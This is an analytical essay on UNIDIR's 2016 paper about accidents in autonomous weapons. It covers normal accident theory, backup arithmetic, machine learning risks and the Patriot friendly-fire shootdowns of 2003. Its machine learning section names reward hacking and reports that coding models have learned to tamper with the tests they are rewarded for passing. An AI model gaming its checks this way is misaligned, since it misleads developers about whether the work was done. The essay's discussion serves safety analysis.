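# The 2016 UNIDIR paper on safety, accidents and unintentional risk in autonomous weapons

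## What the paper is and what it argues

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) is a 17-page paper by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) on what happens when autonomous weapon systems (AWS) do not behave as their designers and users intended. AWS are weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. The paper is the fifth in a series that UNIDIR wrote to inform international talks on such weapons. UNIDIR is an autonomous research institute within the UN that has worked in Geneva since 1980 to connect researchers with governments. Governments and foundations fund its projects, but the paper's views are UNIDIR's alone and do not commit the UN or the sponsors.

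Those talks took place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Its parties decide by consensus and have discussed AWS since 2014. In *Report on Activities*, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' record of the April 2016 round, Wareham (2016) counted 94 countries present, when the treaty had 123 parties. Much of the debate then centred on a "responsibility gap". If a machine decides when, where and whom to attack, there may be no person who can properly answer for a killing that is unlawful. The debate concerned international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs whom and what armed forces may attack in a conflict. Some academics and campaigners wanted states to ban the weapons in advance. Some states thought their existing national procedures for new weapons were enough. Others wanted "meaningful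 human control" over each individual attack, a phrase that states had not tightly defined.

### How the paper came about

UNIDIR thought the debate over autonomous weapons assumed, without examining it, that the weapons would work. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), UNIDIR's invitation to a side event in April of that year, said that discussions of risk had dealt with the legal and ethical risks of systems that function as intended, and hardly at all with technological, strategic and unintentional risks.

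The idea was already some years old. UNIDIR had started a project on the subject in 2013, and the stated aim of the first paper in the series, UNIDIR's *Framing Discussions on the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), was to give policy makers concepts to think with rather than specific recommendations. On 16 October 2014 the institute held an event in New York. The agenda, UNIDIR's *Weapons, technology and human control* (2014), lists a fifteen-minute talk by John Borrie, a senior researcher at the institute, on catastrophic accidents in complex systems and what they imply for meaningful human control. The following month Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, applied the same accident theory to nuclear weapons. Paul Scharre cited Borrie's talk as a related analysis in a report on the operational risks of autonomous weapons for the Center for a New American Security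 (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and UNIDIR's 2016 paper cites Scharre's report in turn.

Discussions at two meetings in the spring of 2016 led to the paper. The first, titled "Technology, Safety and Unintentional Risk", took place in Geneva on 7–8 April (United Nations, 2017) and included fourteen experts. The second was a side event on 11 April, which UNIDIR timed to coincide with the opening day of that year's CCW meeting on AWS. Four of the fourteen experts spoke there: Borrie on unintentional risk, Heather Roff on the risks of combining emerging capacities in new ways, Scharre on strategic stability, and Wendell Wallach, who writes on the ethics of technology, on ways forward.

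The paper names no author, but slides from the side event suggest that Borrie contributed substantially to it. In those slides, *Unintentional risks*, Borrie (2016) defined such risks as those that arise if AWS "do not behave in ways intended by their designers and operators" and showed a table of two rival theories of accidents. He ended by remarking that apportioning responsibility "takes us so far" and asking whether that was enough. The paper includes the table and repeats the remark and the question nearly word for word. However, UNIDIR published the paper as an institutional view and thanked all fourteen experts without implying that they endorsed it.

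Canada, Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands funded the work. The paper cites material from July 2016, so delegates to the April meeting could have heard its argument but could not have read this version. UNIDIR's publications list dates the paper 12 December 2016, the day the CCW's Fifth Review Conference opened (United Nations, 2016). That conference set up a formal group of governmental experts on these weapons.

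### Autonomy, failure and accident

Much of the paper's argument depends on its definitions. UNIDIR defines an autonomous system as one that assesses its surroundings and selects its actions in response, usually in pursuit of goals that people have set. An automated system follows prescriptive rules that allow no deviation. The paper treats autonomy in weapons as a matter of degree, using the scale from the 2014 framing paper, which runs from remotely piloted aircraft through automatic and automated systems to fully autonomous ones. UNIDIR also separates autonomy "in motion", meaning robots and vehicles, from autonomy "at rest", meaning software that plans or advises. It warns that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system, which covers only what happens after launch, may be too narrow if planning or advisory software comes to select targets and plan strikes beforehand. Autonomy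 in that software could then cause a strike to go wrong even if the missile itself had no autonomy.

UNIDIR copies its definition of "failure" from the glossary of the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually known as Directive 3000.09. The directive defines failure as an "actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or an inability to perform as intended or designed. The causes it lists include human error, coding errors, lost communications, enemy hacking, jamming and decoys, and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". This last item makes the definition very wide, because a system can run exactly as its engineers built it and still fail when it meets a situation they did not foresee. UNIDIR adds that a failed system may well keep functioning, but in a very altered way.

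UNIDIR defines an accident as a failure that harms people nobody meant to harm, or that harms people at a time or place nobody intended. The definition depends on intent because autonomous weapons exist to hurt people, so harm alone does not show that something has gone wrong. Not every failure is an accident, since many failures hurt no one. UNIDIR also distinguishes accidents from "inadvertent risk", which covers assumptions, procedures and organisations that make accidents more likely or worse without directly causing them.

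The directive also uses the term "unintended engagement", which the UNIDIR paper never uses, although it describes such events. The term means a use of force that harms people or objects the human operators did not intend to target, including collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. It overlaps largely but not completely with "accident". If a hypothetical drone loses its radio link and comes down in an empty field, that is a failure but neither an accident nor an unintended engagement. If it fires on an ambulance and kills the crew, the event is all three. If it destroys an empty school, that is an unintended engagement but not an accident in UNIDIR's sense, because it harmed only a building. If an armed ground vehicle runs over its own mechanic, that is an accident, but few people would call it an engagement.

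The example of the mechanic also shows why UNIDIR insists that its subject is wider than IHL. Someone could die this way during a peacetime exercise, when the law on whom armed forces may attack does not apply.

These definitions come from a 2012 Pentagon policy whose stated purpose was to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced it, keeps that purpose and, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, repeats the list of causes. UNIDIR's complaint about neglect therefore applies only to the diplomatic debate, and even there UNIDIR concedes in a footnote that several expert panellists at the April 2016 meeting had alluded to unintended risks.

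The paper's one diagram, Figure 1, maps possible causes of failure and comes out of the April expert meeting. Its labels fall into roughly these groups:

- the weapon itself, for instance through coding errors;
- the user, who may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it;
- the interface between the two, which may be badly designed;
- the wider "socio-technical system" of people and institutions around the weapon, where training may be poor;
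- adversaries, who may jam its communications;
- the environment, which may change after launch, so that force that was acceptable when the weapon left is no longer acceptable when it arrives.

Figure 1 also includes friendly forces, hidden interactions and inadvertent interactions. It gives more room than the directive's list of causes to the organisation behind the machine and its operator, with labels for training, cultural biases and insufficient testing. The directive's list mostly covers the machine, its operator and the enemy.

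### Five observations

UNIDIR argues that settling who is responsible for an attack does little to stop a weapon from going wrong, though it does not dismiss the debate over responsibility. Hazardous industries have suffered catastrophic failures despite robust accountability procedures. Some machine learning techniques are likely to produce novel problems in complex and ambiguous surroundings. The most popular remedy, teaming a human with a machine (which the paper calls a "joint cognitive system"), can leave the human with more work and a poorer grasp of what the machine is doing. The body of the paper develops this argument in five observations.

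1. Accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that there is no slack between the parts and trouble in one directly affects the next. UNIDIR takes this from the sociologist Charles Perrow and expects AWS to be systems of this type. Small errors can then grow into disasters before operators see what is happening, as at Chernobyl or on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig.

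2. Machine learning adds hidden interactions of its own. Militaries will probably need it to get the capabilities they want, yet even the people who run a trained network do not fully understand what it has learned, and nobody could formally prove how it would behave. Google had driven its autonomous cars more than two million kilometres on real roads and still wanted considerably more testing, and UNIDIR finds it hard to imagine the equivalent for a weapon that makes its own attack decisions.

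3. Safety always competes with other objectives. A commander may value radio silence above the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down, and may not want it to act too predictably, since the enemy could exploit that. UNIDIR sets this against the more hopeful "high reliability" school, which holds that good organisation can make even very hazardous technology extremely safe.

4. Redundancy, the addition of backups, can itself cause accidents. Each backup is one more part that can fail or interact with the others unexpectedly, and people who trust a backup tend to take more risks. CCW delegates had discussed the human as a backup for the machine and the machine as a backup for the human, and UNIDIR doubts that either is reliable when the human has only a partial picture of what the system is doing.

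5. Design and operation carry values and biases. Designers decide how much risk is tolerable and how much they can leave to chance in testing, and those decisions limit what an operator can later foresee or prevent. Operators have limits of their own, among them a habit of looking only for evidence that confirms what they already think, and a belief that they understand how systems work better than they do.

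The paper raises the danger that autonomous weapons might start or widen a war, but does not analyse it. One sentence mentions "flash crashes", in which trading algorithms interact at high speed with results that nobody intended, and reports that some experts fear similar unanticipated behaviour in future AWS. Another lists the possible outcomes of failure as the killing of one's own side, civilian casualties, and unintended escalation in a crisis. Its example is machines that pursue goals nobody can explain, such as area denial (keeping everyone out of a zone, including friendly forces). The phrase "flash war" appears only as a label in Figure 1 and in footnotes that give the title of Scharre's talk at the side event.

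### The operator as scapegoat

The fifth observation again concerns responsibility. People who favour human-machine teams rely on the human to adapt when something unexpected happens. UNIDIR quotes Wallach's objection that as a system and its surroundings grow more complex, the system's next action becomes harder to anticipate, yet the operator must still anticipate it. The team thus increases the operator's responsibility while reducing the operator's control over events.

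A state could formally close the responsibility gap by making its designers and operators answerable for whatever the weapon does. But if nobody could observe or direct the process that led to the attack, the choice of whom to blame is close to arbitrary, and the people chosen are "designated scapegoats for systems they cannot reasonably understand, let alone control". UNIDIR objects that this is "not much of a system of responsibility" and that it will not help to reduce or prevent accidents in the longer run.

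The paper gives no case in which this has happened. Its argument is based on the limits of operators and draws support from writers on ethics and technology. The most important point for policy comes from the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who argues that technical complexity alone does not create a responsibility gap, because people choose whether to build machines that someone can understand and control. UNIDIR concludes that the problem ultimately falls on those who consider policies that would allow autonomous weapons.

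### Three options for governments

In keeping with the project's aim, the paper closes with a range of options and does not formally recommend one. They descend in ambition.

The most demanding option is a precautionary ban, because the risks of AWS, including accidents, are too great for states to consider introducing them. The ban could be a binding treaty or an international moratorium that lasts until states agree on clear standards for preventing accidents and on how to verify compliance. UNIDIR admits that the prospects "seem dim". It suggests adopting the general-purpose criterion from the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions, under which a treaty forbids things according to their purpose rather than by a fixed list. States could then attach schedules and update them as the technology changes. For any of this to work, UNIDIR argues, those who want to introduce the weapons must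 bear the burden of proving them safe, so that critics don't have to prove them dangerous.

Two legal scholars, Nehal Bhuta and Stavros-Evdokimos Pantazopoulos, proposed the second option, a framework of technical standards with procedures to verify and evaluate AWS, protocols for risk assessment, information and training for users, and "fail-safe" measures. UNIDIR agrees that the risks are diverse, and that regulators need an approach that controls uncertain behaviour and also produces the information needed to manage it. The natural place for such a framework would be the legal review that Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires of states acquiring a new weapon, but UNIDIR considers it unclear, at best, whether one will develop there. It adds that fail-safes may turn out to be a "pipe dream", given its own observations about complexity and redundancy.

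Failing both, governments could at least put accidents on the agenda of the CCW and similar forums. "This might not solve anything", the paper says, but it would alert officials to the problem. Governments could raise the subject in discussions of meaningful human control and the American counterpart, "appropriate human judgement", since in UNIDIR's view delegates had discussed both almost entirely in terms of IHL and whether it is sufficient. The paper proposes starting with two questions: whom would the international community hold accountable for permitting armed machines that are inherently unpredictable and prone to lethal accidents, and how? Both concern the people who allow the weapons into service rather than those operating them when an accident happens.

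UNIDIR is more critical of governments that would rather "wait and see", or that regard an arms race in AWS as basically inevitable. It replies that society shapes technology as well as the other way round, and that hesitation may help bring about harm that policy makers could have avoided. It argues that design and human supervision will not prevent accidents unless policy makers also decide the acceptable boundaries for developing and using these weapons.

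## The accident theory behind the paper

Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory, which underlies UNIDIR's first observation, after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. As he summarises it in the encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, the theory starts from the premise that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Equipment, procedures, operators and surroundings can all fail, so people add backups, buffers and alarms, which deal with most single failures. Problems arise when two or more failures, perhaps trivial ones, interact in a way that no designer anticipated and no training manual covers.

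How easily that happens depends on what Perrow calls interactive complexity. In a "linear" system such as an assembly line, the parts affect one another in a planned and visible order. In a complex system, they sit close together, share components or feed back on each other, and operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) gives the example of an oil tanker that scraped a wreck near New Orleans. The gash was where a tank met the pump room. Oil seeped through to the engine room, evaporated in the heat and exploded. Nobody had intended this connection between the hull and the engines, and the crew could not have known about it.

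The other property is tight coupling. In a tightly coupled system, processes run fast and cannot be delayed, the steps come in a fixed order, and there is little slack in staff or supplies. Substitutes exist only if the designers planned for them. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so engineers can understand a failure even when they cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can take over if a lecturer falls ill. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, failures spread before operators can understand them.

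The two properties also require opposite kinds of organisation. Complex systems need people close to the fault who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need immediate, centrally planned responses. Perrow saw that systems with both properties need both kinds of organisation, but he found no way to combine them.

In his chart of systems, Perrow puts nuclear plants, aircraft and military early warning in the dangerous class, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. He rates "military adventures" as complex but loosely coupled, so a system does not belong to the class just because it is military. UNIDIR places autonomous weapons in this class based on a judgement about future weapons, without measuring their complexity or coupling.

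### Three Mile Island

Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) reconstructed the accident from testimony and logs. It probably began when a faulty valve let water into equipment where it did not belong. A relief valve in the cooling system then stuck open. The control room indicator registered only the command to close, not the valve's actual position, so it showed the valve as closed.

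No instrument measured the water level in the reactor core directly. The operators saw pressure falling in the core but rising in the pressurizer, a connected vessel, and feared that the pressurizer would fill completely, which can cause serious damage. They therefore cut back the pumps supplying emergency water, as they had been trained to do. This deprived the core of cooling. They also had little time, since the steam generators in this design could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with fifteen or thirty in some other designs. So many alarms were going off that the operators had to silence them. More than half the core melted, and Perrow thinks all of it could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident. He counts four failures and argues that the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone.

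In September 1977, before the accident at Three Mile Island, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the same pumps. The plant was running at only about nine per cent of capacity, and the operators found the fault before it damaged the core. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, wrote a memo about the danger, but the company did not send it to all the plants concerned until after Three Mile Island. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, calls the response to Davis-Besse the most notorious of the industry's blind spots in managing safety. In *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, Hopkins (2001) also questioned whether technology made the accident inevitable.

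Perrow replies that such warnings stand out only after an accident. American plants sent their regulator about 2,000 incident reports a year, and the manufacturer's own experts disagreed about the memo because some of them feared the opposite danger. The new instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous when another plant followed them a few months later, and the experts moved back towards the old ones. This supports Perrow's view that operators could not know the right action until they knew which accident they were in. But the valve had failed at least eleven times at other plants, and it would have taken no special foresight to fit an indicator that showed its true position.

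### The more hopeful theory

High reliability theory began with organisations that seemed to do better than Perrow expected. Researchers studied US Navy aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which did hazardous work under time pressure with very few catastrophic failures. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), and UNIDIR reprints his comparison table. Four of its rows matter most for weapons.

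| Question | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| How does safety rank? | It is the organisation's priority | It competes with other objectives |
| What do backups do? | They make a reliable whole from unreliable parts | They often cause accidents, by adding complexity and encouraging risk-taking |
| Who should respond to surprises? | People on the spot | Complexity requires people on the spot, but tight coupling requires central control |
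| Can training prepare people? | Yes, if training and simulation are continuous | Not for operations that are unimagined, highly dangerous or politically unpalatable |

The commander in the UNIDIR paper who prefers radio silence to monitoring illustrates the first row. The choice may be reasonable, since a transmission could give the attack away, but it puts another military objective ahead of safety without anyone being careless. The third row is as much of a problem for autonomous weapons, because nobody is on the spot when a weapon is out of contact. Training is a problem too, because an enemy has every reason to create situations that nobody has rehearsed.

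Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear forces and found high reliability theory inadequate. According to Perrow's entry, Sagan added to normal accident theory by showing how the limits of human reasoning and the interests of rival groups kept organisations from learning. Production pressures and "macho" values took priority over safety.

UNIDIR misdescribes how highly reliable organisations avoid errors. It writes that they recognise that averting errors "requires reducing human variability", and cites the psychologist James Reason's article *Human error* (2000). But Reason wrote almost the opposite: these organisations see human variability as "a force to harness", though they work hard to focus it. In his account, the managers of traditional systems try to eliminate variability. Reliable organisations depend on people who notice that something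 is wrong and adjust in time.

The correct version would have helped UNIDIR's argument in one respect. UNIDIR asks whether methods that work for human organisations can work for machines that operate largely without human oversight. If reliability depends on timely human adjustment, a weapon that nobody can reach lacks what made carriers safe. However, Reason's account also makes a stronger case for keeping a capable human involved than the paper's doubts about human backups suggest. UNIDIR itself credits individuals' intuition with preventing the use of nuclear weapons more than once.

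Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1998), the founders of high reliability theory, accepted in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that Perrow's idea of "normal" accidents appeared well grounded in experience and theory. But they objected that some organisations seemed to be exceptions. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, doubt that these are true exceptions. They argue, as Perrow does, that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled by dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft well apart. Researchers observed aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flying in bad weather without major consequences. In war, speed and other aims compete with safety, so the carriers' peacetime record is weak evidence of how safe autonomous weapons would be in combat.

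### Redundancy in numbers

An example with illustrative figures makes the disagreement over backups easier to follow. Suppose a weapon has two radio links through which an operator can call off an attack, and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both links fail together once in 10,000 attempts (0.01 × 0.01). Now suppose one failure in ten has a cause that disables both links, such as jamming. Shared causes alone then disable both links once in 1,000 attempts, and the total chance of losing both is 0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.00108, roughly eleven times the chance if failures were independent.

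Engineers call it a common-mode failure when a single cause disables both a system and its backups. Dulac and colleagues describe an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. The engines could back one another up only if the mechanics didn't repeat a mistake on all three.

Adding a second firing circuit can involve a trade-off between preventing wrongful firings and ensuring that a weapon fires when ordered. Suppose either of two circuits can fire the weapon, and each independently gives a false command to fire 1% of the time. The chance of a wrongful firing is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%, nearly double that of a single circuit, though the weapon is also more likely to fire when it should. If both circuits must agree, wrongful firings fall to one in 10,000, but the weapon fails to respond to a proper order nearly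 twice as often as with a single circuit.

None of this shows that redundancy usually does harm. Even with the shared cause, a pair of radio links fails about one-ninth as often as a single link. Perrow's own book includes a case in which independent sources of information helped. A faulty 46-cent computer chip caused American command posts to display incoming missiles that did not exist. The staff knew the alarm was false because neither satellites nor radar had detected a launch. UNIDIR's heading, "Redundancy is a cause of accidents", is true of some accidents, but the paper gives no figures on how many accidents backups cause or prevent.

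The same arithmetic applies when a human must approve each attack. If the person sees the target only through the machine's sensors and labels, the person's errors are not independent of the machine's. If each is wrong one time in 100 and half of those failures have a shared cause, both will be wrong about one time in 200, roughly fifty times as often as if their errors were independent. A human supervisor reduces the risk more when they have another source of information and the time to use it.

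### What "inevitable" means

Perrow used the word in more than one way. In his 1981 article, he predicted about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in the United States within five years. In his later book, he called inevitability a characteristic of the system and "not a statement of frequency", and compared it to death, which is normal although each of us dies only once. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes the theory in a third way, as the claim that a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever people do to increase safety.

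One version of the theory holds that an accident becomes almost certain if a system is used enough times. If a system has a constant one in 10,000 chance of an accident on each use, and the uses are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 63% after 10,000 uses and over 99% after 50,000. This version is true but tells us little about complex systems, because the same reasoning applies to simple ones such as lifts and kettles. The theory is also hard to refute, as *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out, because a clean record never rules out a future accident.

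The theory predicts that systems which are both complex and tightly coupled will suffer more accidents from unforeseen interactions than other systems, and that extra safety devices will not remove the problem. This prediction can be tested, and Perrow cites a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties in the petroleum industry and supported the theory. Testing it for autonomous weapons would require comparing different designs over a known number of uses. UNIDIR could not have done this in 2016, when few if any such weapons were in service.

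The disasters that UNIDIR lists, which include Chernobyl and the loss of Challenger and another space shuttle, are weaker evidence for Perrow's theory than they look. Perrow states in an encyclopedia entry that neither Chernobyl nor Challenger was truly a system accident. He writes that designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes, and that both disasters were "clearly avoidable". The entry refers readers to the afterword of the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, which reviews both. MIT Technology Review (2000), in a review of the book, had taken the two disasters as support for Perrow, as UNIDIR does. Reason notes that the Chernobyl operators broke plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another.

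These cases therefore fit UNIDIR's third observation, that safety competes with other objectives. They do not show that accidents will happen despite everyone's best efforts. Perrow thinks avoidable accidents vastly outnumber system accidents, and that pressure to produce is one reason organisations fail to avoid them. A government considering an autonomous weapon still has reason for caution if an accident is avoidable but probably will not be avoided. It also has reason to invest in better management, which would seem pointless if accidents were strictly inevitable.

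### Two further objections

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, has ill-defined concepts and is of very limited use for policy. Perrow concedes the first point, since he says himself that system accidents are rare. The second is also fair, because Perrow classifies marine transport inconsistently. The encyclopedia entry lists it among complex and tightly coupled systems, while the chart in the book places it among the linear ones. UNIDIR's confidence about weapons that did not yet exist therefore needs more support than the paper gives.

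Hopkins also objects to later versions of the theory that bring in group interests and power, which he thinks replace the original rather than extend it. Perrow welcomed Sagan's additions as a development. The dispute matters here because the UNIDIR paper's first observation, about technology, relies on the original theory, while its third, about what organisations want, relies on the later version.

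Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and her co-authors make the more practical objection that Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers redundancy the only engineering remedy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design, or loosen the coupling between its parts, and they can supply a ship with lifeboats without predicting every way it might sink. Dulac and colleagues add that accidents can happen when no component fails. The Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because its software mistook vibration in the landing legs for touchdown and shut off the engines too early, though the legs and software had each done what their designers intended.

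Perrow had already accepted part of this. His encyclopedia entry recommends abandoning some dangerous systems and making others smaller, more linear and more loosely coupled. It also allows that engineers may in time make nuclear plants highly reliable. The remaining disagreement is over how often organisations will accept the trade-offs. On a weapon, looser coupling could mean delaying before firing or requiring new approval when the surroundings change. Both are technically possible, but they sacrifice some of the speed for which a military may have wanted autonomy.

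### The extension to machine learning

UNIDIR's second observation extends Perrow's theory to machine learning. It makes five technical claims, which have aged differently.

The first point, that even the people who run a trained network do not fully understand it, still holds in 2026. Engineers can read every number in a network but cannot use them to fully explain its behaviour.

The second claim, that formal proofs of behaviour are out of reach, is now too broad. Researchers have proved limited properties of some networks, such as that an output stays within certain bounds for a given range of inputs. Small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions have been a standard test case. But a proof needs an exact statement of what the system must do, and nobody has a mathematical definition of "ambulance" that covers every camera angle, all weather and any amount of mud on the vehicle. The claim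 therefore still holds for the decisions that matter most in targeting.

The third claim, that machine learning systems are "stochastic" and therefore hard to predict, needs correcting. Chance plays a large part in training, but many trained networks give the same output every time they receive the same input. Their behavior is still hard to predict on inputs that nobody has tested.

The UNIDIR paper is most dated in its description of interpretability, the study of what networks have learned, as a field in its infancy with crude techniques. By 2025 researchers could identify many of the concepts that large language models represent internally and trace some of the steps between a question and an answer. These methods still explain only part of what a model does and cannot be used to certify that a weapon's targeting network contains no dangerous shortcut.

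The last claim is that machine learning systems tend to be tightly coupled, because many consist of a single opaque network. But opacity is different from coupling, which in Perrow's sense depends on time and slack, and therefore on what surrounds the network. A system is tightly coupled if the network's output fires a gun at once, but much less so if the same output goes to an analyst who has an hour to check it. UNIDIR's argument is therefore stronger for fast weapons than for slow ones, even when both use the same software.

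UNIDIR then turns to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei and colleagues use a cleaning robot to illustrate five ways a learning system can go wrong. The robot might knock over a vase because that is quicker (negative side effects), or cover up a mess so it no longer sees it (reward hacking). Its owners cannot check every decision it makes (scalable oversight). It might try a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration), or carry habits from a factory into an office where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

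Most of these problems carry over easily to weapons. A hypothetical missile rewarded only for destroying its target would not learn to avoid hitting the house next door. Establishing whether a target was lawful takes time and expertise, so trainers may rely on signals of success that are easier to check. A weapon cannot safely learn by firing at things to see what happens, so it must learn largely from simulations and recorded data, which makes distributional shift more likely when it is used on a real battlefield. UNIDIR's example is a weapon that is allowed to attack any unidentified moving vehicle and then encounters an ambulance or a bus full of civilians.

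UNIDIR illustrates reward hacking with a poorly fitting example, a system that is supposed to recognise tanks but has learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones because the weather differed between the training pictures. The system has learned a shortcut that works in training and fails when conditions change, which is closer to distributional shift than to cheating a reward. UNIDIR makes this connection in a footnote, where it credits the story to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who used it to illustrate a change of context, and describes it as "possibly apocryphal". The distinction affects the remedy, because the tank problem calls for more varied pictures and a way to detect unfamiliar conditions, rather than the better rewards that would address reward hacking.

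All five problems remain open. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated reward hacking with an imaginary robot in 2016, and the behavior is now common in real systems. Coding models rewarded for passing tests have learned to tamper with the tests or write programs that satisfy only those tests. This evidence comes from software, not weapons, but it shows that a system can score well on its developers' own measure without doing the job they wanted.

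## What accidents, experiments and war games show

The UNIDIR paper takes its examples of accidents from nuclear power, spaceflight, oil drilling and aviation, and does not examine any weapon accident in detail. One closely relevant case dates from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly jets, killing three aircrew. Scharre (2016) had already examined both losses in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, which the UNIDIR paper cites.

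### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot's computer classifies whatever its radar detects. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Patriot's designers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more cluttered and mistakes are more likely. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years as a psychologist working with the system.

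A Patriot missile shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado early on 23 March 2003, local time, as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They queried the object electronically and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

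The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have reflected the weapons Iraq actually had. If the crew had waited to fire, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

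The electronic query should have revealed the mistake. Coalition aircraft could identify themselves with an encrypted code or a simpler unencrypted one. The Tornado did not respond to the encrypted query, probably because of a power fault that its cockpit did not display, and the battery had never loaded the unencrypted codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, though a power fault might have stopped the Tornado from sending either code.

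The board also blamed training that taught crews to react quickly and trust the system, and flight routes that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring unit. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was isolated from its headquarters. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports a simpler explanation from US Central Command, that the Tornado's transponder had failed and the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures.

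On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Accounts of the cause conflict. In Central Command's version, summarised in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the other operators more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches.

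Hawley describes a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. After the Tornado was lost, commanders had put launchers on standby so that somebody would take a second look before firing. When the track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order amounted to a command to fire. There was no target where the computer had sent the missile, and its seeker picked up the Hornet.

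Both accounts support UNIDIR's doubts about backups. If Central Command is right, the agreement between the batteries was weak confirmation, because they used the same kind of equipment and influenced each other. If Hawley is right, a precaution adopted after one shootdown helped cause the next.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. It also found that air-defence units did not share a common picture of the airspace. Patriot's largely automatic operation was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace crowded with friendly aircraft, and the board recommended more operator control. It judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because crews engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened defended areas, and none of those missiles did any damage.

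Two of Patriot's eleven engagements, or 18%, were therefore against friendly aircraft. The coalition flew 41,000 sorties, so the two losses amount to about one in 20,000. The figures differ so much because friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. If the computer classified 99.99% of sorties correctly, it would still mistake about four of the 41,000 for missiles. It would report these alongside the nine real missiles, so an operator who trusted its missile alerts would be wrong nearly a third of the time.

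Scharre treats both shootdowns as normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The term fits the Tornado less well than the Hornet, because the Army had already seen the identification failures in exercises and Hawley had warned about the Army's use of automation in a 1992 paper. Scharre accepts that better design and training could have prevented some of the failures behind the Tornado's loss. Both cases also involved fixed rules and human supervisors, so they provide good evidence about human-machine teams but little about machine learning. Two losses in one campaign can show how such accidents happen, but they can't establish a rate for other weapons.

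### Damage before anyone can intervene

Scharre's main argument is that risk depends on both how often a weapon fails and how much damage it can do before a human can correct it. That damage depends on the weapon's ammunition, speed and reach, and on how long people take to notice and respond. He compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars, supposing that the same fault makes each mistake friendly or civilian objects for targets.

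| Weapon | Who chooses the target | What the fault could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | A person launches it at a known or likely radar | Hit one wrong object near the intended target, within about four and a half minutes |
| Harpy, a loitering munition | The weapon searches a wide area for over two and a half hours | Hit one wrong object anywhere in that area; operators may be unable to recall others already in the air |
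| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | A person approves each target the drone finds | Send one missile astray before the person stops approving attacks |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The drone finds and attacks several targets | Keep attacking wrong objects until it runs out of ammunition |

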